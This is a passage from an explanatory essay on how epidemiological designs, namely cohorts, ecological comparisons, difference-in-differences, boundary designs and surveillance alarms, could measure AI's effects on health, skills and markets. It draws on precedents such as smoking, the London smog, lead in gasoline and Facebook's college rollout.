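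Teenagers also choose how much to use chatbots, so researchers could look for hidden differences between heavy and light users by tracking an outcome that chatbots are very unlikely to affect, such as new food allergies. If heavy users developed more allergies, the groups would probably differ in some way the researchers had missed. Among the doctors, smokers died more often from accidents and other external causes, which Doll and colleagues attribute mainly to habits that went along with smoking, such as heavy drinking. This difference accounted for less than 3% of the smokers' excess deaths, so it did little to weaken the overall result.

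### How many people a cohort needs

The size of a cohort depends mainly on how small a difference researchers want to detect. If a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other develop the outcome, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). If 5% of light users become depressed in a year and 6% of heavy users do, then n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 people per group. If the rate among heavy users is 10%, the difference is five times as large and about 430 people per group are enough, which is about one-nineteenth as many.

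Detecting the smaller difference would therefore require 16,300 participants. If a fifth of them dropped out at random, researchers would have to recruit about 20,400. If their measure of chatbot use also had a reliability of only 0.5, the number would roughly double, to about 41,000. That is more than the number of men in the doctors' study. Adjusting for confounders or recruiting groups of unequal size could raise the number further.

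A larger cohort reduces the role of chance but does not reduce confounding. A rise from 5% to 6% is a relative risk of 1.2, with an E-value of 1.7, whether the study has 16,000 participants or 16 million. Researchers with a limited budget may therefore learn more by measuring loneliness, sleep and family problems well than by recruiting another 10,000 people.

### Harms that take decades to appear

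Cigarettes became common among young British men around the First World War, but their full effect on death rates took more than 50 years to develop. In the 1950s, doctors in their seventies and eighties who smoked cigarettes died at 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers of the same age. By the 1990s the ratio was 2.83, because the later smokers had typically smoked heavily since their youth. A study that ended in 1960 would have greatly underestimated the danger to older men.

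This delay also answers one of Fisher's arguments. He pointed out that smoking had increased much more among women than among men, while lung cancer had increased faster among men. But as Doll and Hill had noted in 1950, most women who were old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started.

Long delays are a bigger problem for studies of AI than of tobacco because a new model may replace the old one within months. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the chatbot that caused it will be out of use long before anyone measures the harm. The results would still be useful if the harm came from a feature that later products share, such as being available at any hour or agreeing too readily with the user. Researchers should therefore record such features as well as the model's name, so they can group similar products from different years.

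Researchers can also measure outcomes that appear earlier, such as sleep, time spent with friends, or scores on a depression questionnaire. Comparing scores takes fewer participants than comparing rates of diagnosis. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 people per group. But an early outcome is useful only if it predicts the later harm, and researchers may misinterpret it. Doctors once considered smoker's cough harmless, and patients with chronic bronchitis would light a cigarette in the morning to help clear their chests.

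Adding questions about AI to an existing cohort avoids some of these difficulties. If a study has measured teenagers' moods every year since 2019, researchers can check whether those who later became heavy chatbot users were growing unhappier before they started. But an existing cohort may be too small to detect a modest effect, or may contact its members only every few years. A harm that takes 20 years to develop will also take as long to appear in an existing cohort as in a new one, unless the existing cohort's members were exposed earlier.

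In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set up a cohort study linking people's AI use to their health over time. Most research on AI's effects was short experiments on specific tasks, which they compared to studying diet by measuring a single meal. Research on employment is further ahead, since economists in Denmark have linked workers' answers about chatbots to official records of their pay and hours.

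## Ecological studies and natural experiments, with air pollution as the example

A cohort study needs people whose exposure differs. Everyone in a city breathes much the same air, so researchers studying whether air pollution kills people had to compare a city with itself at other times, or with other cities. Ambient exposure to AI, which comes from other people's use, calls for similar comparisons.

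### Counting deaths in the London smog

On December 5, 1952, an unusually dense fog, thick with coal smoke, settled over London for four days. Thousands more people than usual died that month, but their death certificates listed bronchitis, pneumonia, heart disease and other common illnesses. Logan, in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, estimated the toll from the weekly number of deaths registered in Greater London:

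| Week ending | Deaths registered |
|---|---|
| December 6 | 2,062 |
| December 13 | 4,703 |
| December 20 | 3,138 |
| December 27 | 2,234 |

London had 7,841 deaths in the weeks ending December 13 and 20. Using the week before as the baseline gives 4,124 expected deaths and an excess of 3,717. That baseline may be slightly too high, because the fog began on the Friday of that week. Using the average for the same weeks in the previous five years gives an excess of 4,075. Logan put the excess at about 4,000.

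Logan also checked whether something other than the fog, such as a national epidemic, could explain the rise. In the week ending December 13, deaths rose by 2,641 among Greater London's 8.5 million people, but by only 164 among the 14 million people in the other large towns of England and Wales.

Estimates of the smog's death toll differ mainly because people disagree about when to stop counting. From December 21 to the end of February, London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier. The government blamed influenza, but records from a general practice and a vaccine trial suggest that influenza caused only 1,000 to 1,400 of these extra deaths. If the smog caused all the rest, it killed about 11,000 people, including 4,000 in the first two weeks. However, Logan noted that deaths also rose in the other towns in early January, which suggests that some of London's later deaths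 had another cause. The figure of 4,000 is well supported, but the larger one depends on how many of the later deaths the smog caused.

### Six cities and six levels of pollution

Ordinary air pollution has no clear start date, so researchers can't compare deaths before and after it began. Earlier studies compared annual death rates across US cities, but critics pointed out that they didn't directly control for smoking. In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) therefore followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and adjusted for each person's smoking and other risks. After adjustment, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). Pollution was associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with deaths from all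 other causes combined.

The study had thousands of participants but only six levels of pollution, because everyone in a city got the same value. Any other characteristic of the cities that happened to rise with pollution could have produced the same pattern, and recruiting more people in those cities would not have helped. Such coincidences are common with only six cities. A characteristic unrelated to pollution has about a 5% chance of having a correlation with it of 0.81 or stronger, positive or negative. With 50 cities, there would be the same chance of a correlation of just 0.28 or stronger.

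In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study to set new limits on fine particles, and industry, members of Congress and some scientists attacked the study. Critics argued that Dockery and colleagues might not have adjusted well enough for smoking, passive smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent long-term exposure. Some demanded the raw data, which Harvard had collected under promises of confidentiality.

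Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund in roughly equal shares, to organize an independent reanalysis. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports that a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa audited a sample of the records, found few errors, and calculated a ratio of 1.28, close to the original 1.26. Adjusting for exercise, lung function and marital status made little difference. When the team allowed for the decline in pollution during the study, the association became much weaker, but chance still could not easily explain it.

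Six cities were too few for most of the other checks, so the team ran them on an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Neighboring cities tended to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they were not fully independent evidence. Adjusting for this weakened the association between fine particles and deaths, as did adjusting for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The reanalysis therefore did much to answer the charge that Dockery and colleagues had missed an obvious confounder, but it left open how much of the harm was due to fine particles.

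According to HealthDay, researchers later extended the six-city study to 1998, as the air became cleaner, and again found an association between fine particles and deaths. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study of Medicare records that found higher death rates even where pollution was below the national limit.

### The ecological fallacy

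Dockery and colleagues knew which of their participants smoked and which had died. An ecological study compares groups rather than individuals, so it may have only averages, which can be misleading about individuals.

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used 1930 US census data to demonstrate the problem. Among people aged 10 and over, 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.12. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.53, so states with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

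The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Two hypothetical states show how this reverses the association:

| | Immigrants' share of population | Illiteracy among immigrants | Illiteracy among native-born | Illiteracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 20% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| State B | 2% | 12% | 8% | 8% |

Immigrants are less literate than other residents in both states, yet the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy. Concluding from the last column that immigrants are more literate would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups.

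Grouping can also exaggerate a real association. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the census's nine regions.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If pay falls most in occupations where many people use AI, the users may be earning less. Or they may be earning more while colleagues who don't use AI lose work to them. The occupation's average pay could fall in either case.

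### When the harm belongs to the group

Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, and ecological studies have had a poor reputation ever since. According to Harvard Medical School, a team of researchers accepted Robinson's calculations but thought other scientists had read too much into them. Group data are appropriate when the question is about the group. For instance, concentration is a property of a whole market, and government accountability, which oil wealth can reduce, is a property of a whole country.

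Financial herding is an example involving AI. Suppose 1,000 investors are considering whether to buy or sell a stock. If they decide independently, perhaps half buy and half sell. If they all ask the same chatbot, 900 may buy, and the price may swing sharply. Each investor may have received sensible advice, and no single investor's records would reveal a problem, because the harm comes from how similar the decisions are. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked for this effect by studying the stock market during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, and reports early evidence that AI-induced herding creates a new risk for the whole market.

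### Difference-in-differences

Cities, occupations and markets differ in many ways, so a simple comparison between them is rarely convincing. Researchers get better evidence from a natural experiment, a change in exposure caused by something unrelated to the outcome. One way to analyze such a change is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a group that wasn't exposed:

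effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Logan similarly compared London's rise in deaths with the rise in other towns. For an AI example, suppose one school district starts allowing AI for homework in autumn 2025 while its neighbor continues to forbid it. Students in both districts write a supervised essay without AI each spring.

| | Average score, spring 2025 | Average score, spring 2026 | Change |
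|---|---|---|---|
| District that allows AI | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| District that forbids AI | 63 | 61 | −2 |

The estimated effect is −5 − (−2), or −3 points. Comparing only the 2026 scores would give a gap of 6 points, but 3 of those existed before the rule changed. Comparing the first district only with its own past would give a fall of 5 points, but scores also fell by 2 where the rule stayed the same.

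The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that scores in both districts would have changed by the same amount if neither had changed its rule. The districts can start at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether scores in the two districts were changing by the same amount in earlier years. If the first district had already been losing one point a year more than its neighbor, the rule may account for only 2 of the 3 points.

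Trends that were parallel in the past may not stay parallel. The first district might have allowed AI because it was losing experienced teachers, and that loss could itself have lowered the scores.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The nearest precedent for studying AI this way is a study of Facebook's spread. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one group of colleges after another until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

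Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with time on the platform and was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk.

The estimate includes effects on students who never joined, such as those whose friends spent less time with them. Experiments that pay a few people to leave a social network can't measure these effects, because the people around them stay on it.

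Facebook reached colleges at different times, which can bias a simple analysis. Such an analysis may use colleges that already have Facebook as a comparison for colleges that get it later. If the harm at the earlier colleges is still growing, their worsening trend will hide some of the harm at the later ones. Braghieri and colleagues reached similar results with newer methods that avoid this problem. They also allowed early and late colleges to have different steady trends, which matters because Facebook started at Harvard and reached less selective colleges later.

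The study measured outcomes through students' own reports, and the Facebook of 2004 differed from today's social media. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out that the 2004 site had no content feed or general photo sharing. The study is good evidence that early Facebook harmed students' mental health, but weaker evidence about the platforms teenagers use now.

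### The river that divided China's heating

Exposure sometimes changes abruptly at a line on a map. China's government provided free or heavily subsidized coal for winter heating in cities north of the Huai River but not in cities to the south. People just north and just south of the river should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in life expectancy at the river could be due to the coal smoke. Researchers fit one curve to the cities on each side and measure the gap where the curves meet the river. This boundary design is known as regression discontinuity:

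effect = predicted outcome just north of the river − predicted outcome just south of it

Chen et al. (2013), in *Evidence on the impact of sustained exposure to air pollution*, estimated that concentrations of airborne particles were 55% higher in the north and life expectancy was 5.5 years lower (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). That meant a loss of more than 2.5 billion years of life across the 500 million people who lived there.

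In *Evidence on the deleterious impact of sustained use of polynomial regression*, Gelman and Zelizer objected to the polynomial curves that Chen et al. had fitted. A polynomial is an equation with squared and higher terms, and its curve can bend sharply to pass near a few unusual points. If it bends to fit cities far from the river, it may swing up or down at the river and create a gap there. Gelman (2018) later wrote in a blog post that this bending, driven by points at the edge of the data, produced the entire estimated effect.

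Ebenstein, Fan and colleagues (2017) repeated the river comparison with newer data in *New Evidence on the Impact of Sustained Exposure to Air Pollution*. They estimated that each additional 10 micrograms of PM10 (particles smaller than 10 micrometers) per cubic meter of air shortens life by 0.64 years (interval 0.21 to 1.07). Several other methods gave similar results, including some that don't assume a particular shape for the curve. The lower end of the interval is a third of the estimate, while in the first study it was about a seventh of the 5.5-year estimate.

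This largely answers the objection to the polynomial, but another remains. Gelman and Imbens (2025) argue that boundary designs are most believable when the quantity that defines the boundary predicts the outcome sensibly, as earlier test scores predict later ones. They see no particular reason for life expectancy to change consistently with distance from a river. Other studies, including the six-city one, have firmly established that pollution shortens lives, so the river comparison matters mainly for estimating how large the loss is.

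### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted about four weeks. It was a promising natural experiment because the decision had nothing to do with how well Italian programmers were working. Researchers compared programmers in Italy with those in neighboring or similar countries, using public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

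| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Result of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Austria, France | About two weeks | New software releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days; experienced users did slightly less routine work |
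| Bonabi and colleagues (2025) | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, the ban, and four weeks after | Productivity fell by 6.4% and use of new programming languages by 8.4% |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found the 50% fall only in releases, which are finished versions of a program. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used a larger sample and different outcomes, and reached a very different conclusion, that ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down, perhaps because they struggled to spot its mistakes. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found instead that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. It argues that a few days are too short to study software development, which goes through repeated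 cycles of design, coding and testing.

These studies look more precise than they are because they include so many programmers. *Beyond Code* covers 88,022 of them, but only one country had a ban, so anything else that happened in Italy that month could affect the result. A pollution study of only six cities has a similar problem. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, partly avoided this problem by comparing companies within Italy. Those most exposed to ChatGPT lost about 9% of their market value during the ban relative to those least exposed, though this measures what investors expected, not what the companies produced.

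Many people also evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, and other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available. If evaders and non-users are unaffected, then:

average effect = share who lost access × effect of losing access

Suppose 60% of programmers used ChatGPT and a third of them evaded the ban, so that 40% lost access. If losing access lowers a programmer's output by 10%, average output falls by only 4%. Researchers who know what share lost access can divide the 4% by that share to recover the 10%. But evading a ban takes time, which Kreitmeir and Raschky thought might explain the early fall in releases. In that case the ban lowered the evaders' output too, and dividing would exaggerate the effect of losing ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that VPNs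 and other chatbots made little difference to their results.

Effects can also cross the border. Programmers in different countries often work on the same project, so the French may have picked up work that the Italians dropped. If Italian output fell by 4% and French output rose by 2%, difference-in-differences would give a fall of 6%. If the French had been waiting for Italian code, their output would have fallen too, and the estimate would be too small.

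### Outages and short breaks from AI

Service outages are harder to evade because they come without warning and affect every country at once. They also recur, so an unrelated event on one day matters less. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. This is fairly direct evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to trade. However, outages could mislead if heavy demand causes them, because demand may be highest on unusual days.

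An outage shows how much people depend on AI now, not how much harm years of use have done. In the earlier essay example, students averaged 60 before AI, and now average 72 with it and 56 without it. If the AI fails on the day of an assignment, their scores fall by 16 points. Of that drop, 12 points are help that AI was giving them and 4 are skill they have lost since 2019, but the outage shows only the total. Scores would also fall by 16 points if the students had lost no skill and AI had raised their scores by 16.

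Researchers can also create an interruption. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week and randomly assigned them to a two-week or one-day break. The paper reports that the longer break made participants less lonely and increased their social interaction. Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends. But two weeks may be too short to reverse a slow change, and the participants' friends and colleagues could go on using AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a whole community adopts it.

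### Rollouts and local rules

A product that reaches some places before others allows comparisons over months instead of hours. Google made AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to study visits to Wikipedia from search engines. They compared nearly 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles:

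| | Average monthly visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

The English articles lost 663 visits each and the German ones 68, but subtracting these losses would be misleading because the English articles started with nearly seven times as many visits. The parallel-trends assumption is more plausible for percentages here, so the comparison uses ratios. English visits fell to 0.843 of their earlier level and German visits to 0.892. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.945, a fall of about 5.5% relative to the German articles. With French articles as the comparison, the fall was 4.8%. The two estimates are close, and English traffic had followed the same trend as German and French traffic in the five months before the change.

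Since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, the effect on a search that did show a summary was probably larger. A lost visit is not necessarily a harm, because the reader may have got a correct answer from the summary. Lost visits would become a harm if Wikipedia also lost contributors and its articles got worse, which would take longer to appear.

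Differences in local rules are more common than national rollouts but harder to interpret. Schools and employers often choose their rules in response to the outcomes researchers want to study, and students can still use AI at home when their school forbids it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) instead compares courses in which AI could easily do the students' work with courses in which it couldn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. This comparison doesn't depend on who chose to allow AI, but instructors have since changed their policies and grading, so grades may reflect those changes as well as students' use of AI.

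A legal threshold could provide a boundary that software doesn't cross. Suppose a law restricted the use of AI in hiring at firms with more than 100 employees. Researchers could compare firms just above and just below the limit, and firm size should be a more plausible predictor of hiring than distance from a river is of life expectancy. The comparison would fail if firms stayed at 100 employees to avoid the law, but this would show up as an unusual number of firms of exactly that size.

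Comparisons can also be too short to detect slow harms. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) studies the seven days before and after changes in the price or quality of AI models, because other events are more likely to affect the results over longer periods. A week may be enough to see a change in how people write reviews, but not a loss of skill or a fall in hiring. Gradual rollouts allow longer comparisons, but only until the technology reaches every place. Researchers lost colleges without Facebook as a comparison group in 2006, and Europe as a comparison for AI Overviews in 2025. To use the next rollout, they would need to start measuring the outcome before it begins, both in places that get the technology early and in places that get it later.

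## Building surveillance indicators and setting alarm thresholds

A surveillance indicator is a quantity that researchers measure in the same way year after year, so that they can notice a change in the population even if nobody predicted it. A study usually starts with a suspected cause and ends when researchers have estimated its effect, whereas surveillance continues indefinitely. It also gives later studies measurements from before a rollout, which they would otherwise lack.

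Surveillance rarely establishes why something changed. *National Environmental Public Health Tracking Program* (McGeehin, Qualters and Niskar, 2004) describes a US network for tracking environmental hazards and warns that the network can't answer questions about the causes of disease, although it can suggest hypotheses for other studies to test. An indicator can still change policy when combined with other evidence, as a survey of Americans' blood did in the early 1980s.

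### Blood lead and gasoline

From 1976 to 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a general government survey, measured lead in the blood of about 10,000 Americans. Over the same years, refiners put less lead in gasoline, largely because of new EPA limits. Lead use in gasoline fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000, and average blood lead fell from 16 micrograms per deciliter to less than 10. The share of young children with at least 30 micrograms, then the official danger level, fell from 4.65% in the first half of the survey to 2.07% in the second. These figures appear in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 1983), a federal appeals court ruling on the EPA limits.

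Blood lead and gasoline lead both fell in the late 1970s, but so did many other things, so the shared decline is weak evidence that one caused the other. The court reasoned that only gasoline could explain the pattern, because blood lead peaked each summer when gasoline lead did, while lead from paint and food stayed roughly constant all year. Mother Jones' *A Little Bit of Chart History for Wednesday* (2017) reports that extra driving was not the real cause of the summer peaks, which weakens the court's argument.

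Better evidence came from Italy. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) reports that researchers in Turin changed the isotope (the atomic variety) of the lead in gasoline, and the isotope in people's blood changed too. In the same issue, Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, writes that the link in the US survey remained strong after adjustment for age, race, sex, income, urban living and lead solder in food cans. He estimates that the reductions in gasoline lead caused a 40% drop in blood lead.

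In February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on relaxing its limit on lead in gasoline. All 60 independent health professionals who replied opposed this, and in October the agency adopted a stricter rule of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline. The court upheld the rule and found that the health evidence would have justified banning lead from gasoline entirely. But it criticized the agency for not explaining, on health grounds, why it had chosen 1.1 grams. The EPA could have used its survey data to estimate average blood lead under other limits, but did not. In 1985 it cut the limit to 0.1 grams from January 1986, and expected this to bring the blood lead of 172,000 children below 25 micrograms in 1986 alone.

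An executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, objected that in more than 60 years nobody had identified anyone harmed by lead in the general air. Bernard Goldstein, an EPA official, replied in EPA Journal that this avoided the issue. He argued that a poisoned child also took in lead from paint, water and food, so nobody could blame gasoline alone, but the child would have been less sick without the lead from gasoline.

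The same survey also showed an unexpected correlation between blood lead and blood pressure. Doctors did not recognize high blood pressure as a sign of lead poisoning, and studies of lead workers, who had much more lead in their blood, had not generally found extra heart attacks and strokes. Goldstein called a causal role unproven, and the EPA did not rely on it when setting the 1985 schedule. Other researchers could test the hypothesis against existing blood pressure data.

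### Choosing what to measure

A good indicator has a baseline from before the exposure. Examiners can establish one for scores on a supervised essay by re-marking scripts from 2019, but there is no way to get one for a survey question about chatbots first asked in 2024.

An indicator also needs a fixed definition. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues) recommends a standard case definition so that reports from different sources are comparable. The court noted that lowering the danger level for lead from 30 to 25 micrograms would almost double the number of children with "excessive" lead, although no child's blood would have changed. Average blood lead would also have stayed the same, so it is worth publishing averages as well as counts above a threshold.

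Subgroups matter because a national figure can hide a local problem. In the lead survey, 2.1% of rural children had 30 micrograms or more, about half the national share, but the figure for rural Black children was 10%. Mother Jones suggests that plotting different groups of children separately on an early chart of blood lead may have helped reveal the connection with gasoline.

An indicator should produce results soon enough for someone to act on them, and the people whose conduct it reflects shouldn't be able to improve it without improving anything else. These qualities can conflict. German and colleagues point out that making a system better at detecting events may make it slower or more complicated.

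Much of the delay in detecting a harm depends on whether the indicator measures exposure, an early effect or the final harm. For lead, the exposure was the metal in gasoline and then in blood, an early effect was a change in enzyme levels, and the final harm included lost IQ points. For students' writing, the exposure might be weekly AI use, the early effect might be lower scores on short unaided exercises, and the final harm might be adults who can't write or judge an argument by themselves.

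Exposure indicators change first but are the hardest to interpret. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Hazard Surveillance* explains that acting on them generally requires an established link between exposure and harm. Without one, a rise in AI use is not enough to trigger an alarm. Hertz-Picciotto (1996) concludes that exposure data are enough for well-recognized hazards, but that finding unrecognized ones requires linked data on exposure and outcomes at the same geographic scale. An education ministry that records AI use by school but publishes essay scores only by region could not match the two by school.

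### Agreeing on categories and measuring continuously

When a harm is always present, an alarm has to respond to changes in it. Gomez and colleagues, whose stress test exposed this problem, propose tolerance-based monitoring. It has three steps: agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances, the limits beyond which a company must report a change.

Common categories should come first because companies now count different things. OpenAI looks for signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal intent, while Anthropic looks for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that the AI's judgment replaces the user's. These categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the counts. Banks had the same difficulty with losses from operational failures until they agreed on common categories under the Basel II rules.

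Continuous measurement is also missing. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

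The 0.07% figure covers only psychosis and mania. Gomez and colleagues also apply it to suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counts those separately. Some users appear in more than one row, so the shares can't be added. If ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, as Mengesha and colleagues report for December 2025, 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people.

That is a large number of people, but a single disclosure can't show whether it is growing. A second figure would help only if OpenAI measured it the same way, and the company warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable. This is a serious problem for rare conditions. Suppose 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier detects 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 other users, so the company reports 700, or 0.07%. The next version detects the same 400 but wrongly flags 500. The reported share rises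 to 0.09%, an increase of more than a quarter, even though the users haven't changed.

OpenAI could turn the disclosure into a time series by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for several months and publishing both results. Even then, the share might rise because more people in distress were turning to ChatGPT, so researchers would also need data on distress among people who don't use it.

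OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests of new models, and the results could also be tracked as a series. But the tests measure how a model responds rather than how users fare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the test cases are deliberately hard, that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and that the tests may change.

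Setting tolerances requires a reliable data series. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting when a measure spikes above its baseline, shows a sustained increase over a set period, or crosses the threshold for a particular harm. For example, if the share of users with signs of suicidal intent normally varied between 0.14% and 0.16%, a regulator might require a report if it reached 0.18% in any month or stayed above 0.16% for six months. Establishing the baseline would take a lot of data. Private developers hold most of it and would probably have to pool it. If they set tolerances without the first two steps, each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

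### Tracking harm and exposure together

A tolerance for the share of users harmed would miss an increase that came only from having more users. Mengesha and colleagues therefore track exposure and harm per exposure separately and sort the results into four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

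If the data can't establish a direction for either trend, Mengesha and colleagues call the case unclassifiable. They estimated that chatbots and self-harm was a "mitigating" case, because conversations grew faster than bad responses. The probability of that label was only 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. The label also fits poorly with a harm that grew by two-thirds, and they advise reading it alongside the totals.

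They also had no monthly series, so they applied OpenAI's single figure of 0.15% to every month of both years, and estimated exposure grew only because the number of users did. If chatbots had been making more of their users suicidal, this calculation could not have detected it. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which probably overstates how often chatbots responded badly in ordinary use.

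The method compares only two periods, so it would miss a spike that reversed within a year. It also starts from a precise question about a known harm, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it won't identify new ways for harm to occur.

### An alarm that adds up small changes

An indicator that arrives every month needs a rule for when to investigate. The simplest is to sound an alarm when one month's value is far from the baseline. That would have worked for the London smog, but it is slow to catch a small shift that persists. A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead:

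S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

z(t) is the number of standard deviations between this month's value and the baseline, where positive means worse. The allowance k is usually half the shift that researchers want to detect, and subtracting it each month keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The sum S never falls below zero, so a run of good months can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

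Suppose a monthly survey measures depression among teenagers, with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

No monthly value is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline, so an alarm threshold of 2 standard deviations would never have been reached. The cumulative sum, however, passes 4 in month 9.

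A lower threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones. With k = 0.5, and if monthly values are independent and follow a bell curve, the averages are approximately:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

A single-month rule that gives a false alarm only once every 28 years would take about 25 months to detect the same shift. Smaller shifts take longer to detect under either rule. With h = 4, the cumulative sum takes about 27 months to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

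Real indicators are more complicated. Blood lead rose every summer, so analysts would have had to subtract the usual seasonal pattern to avoid a false alarm each year. The right threshold also depends on the response to an alarm. If an alarm only prompts an analyst to check the data, a false one every few years does little harm, but an alarm that automatically restricted a product would need a much higher threshold.

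### Watching twenty indicators at once

An agency looking for unpredicted harms will want many indicators, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose it checks 20 independent indicators every quarter, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the agency has a 64% chance of at least one every quarter, even if nothing has changed. If it checks each indicator in five separate subgroups, that chance exceeds 99%.

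One remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and allow each indicator a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm then falls to about 5%, but the agency will miss more real changes. If an indicator has worsened by two standard deviations, the chance of detecting the change in a given quarter falls from about 64% to 21%.

Another remedy is to keep the 5% rule but act only when the same indicator raises an alarm in two consecutive quarters. The false-alarm rate is again 0.25% (5% of 5%), and the chance of catching a lasting change of two standard deviations is about 41%, but waiting for the second alarm delays action by a quarter. Indicators that share a data source can also produce false alarms together, so five alarms from one survey may be only one piece of evidence.

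### How indicators go wrong

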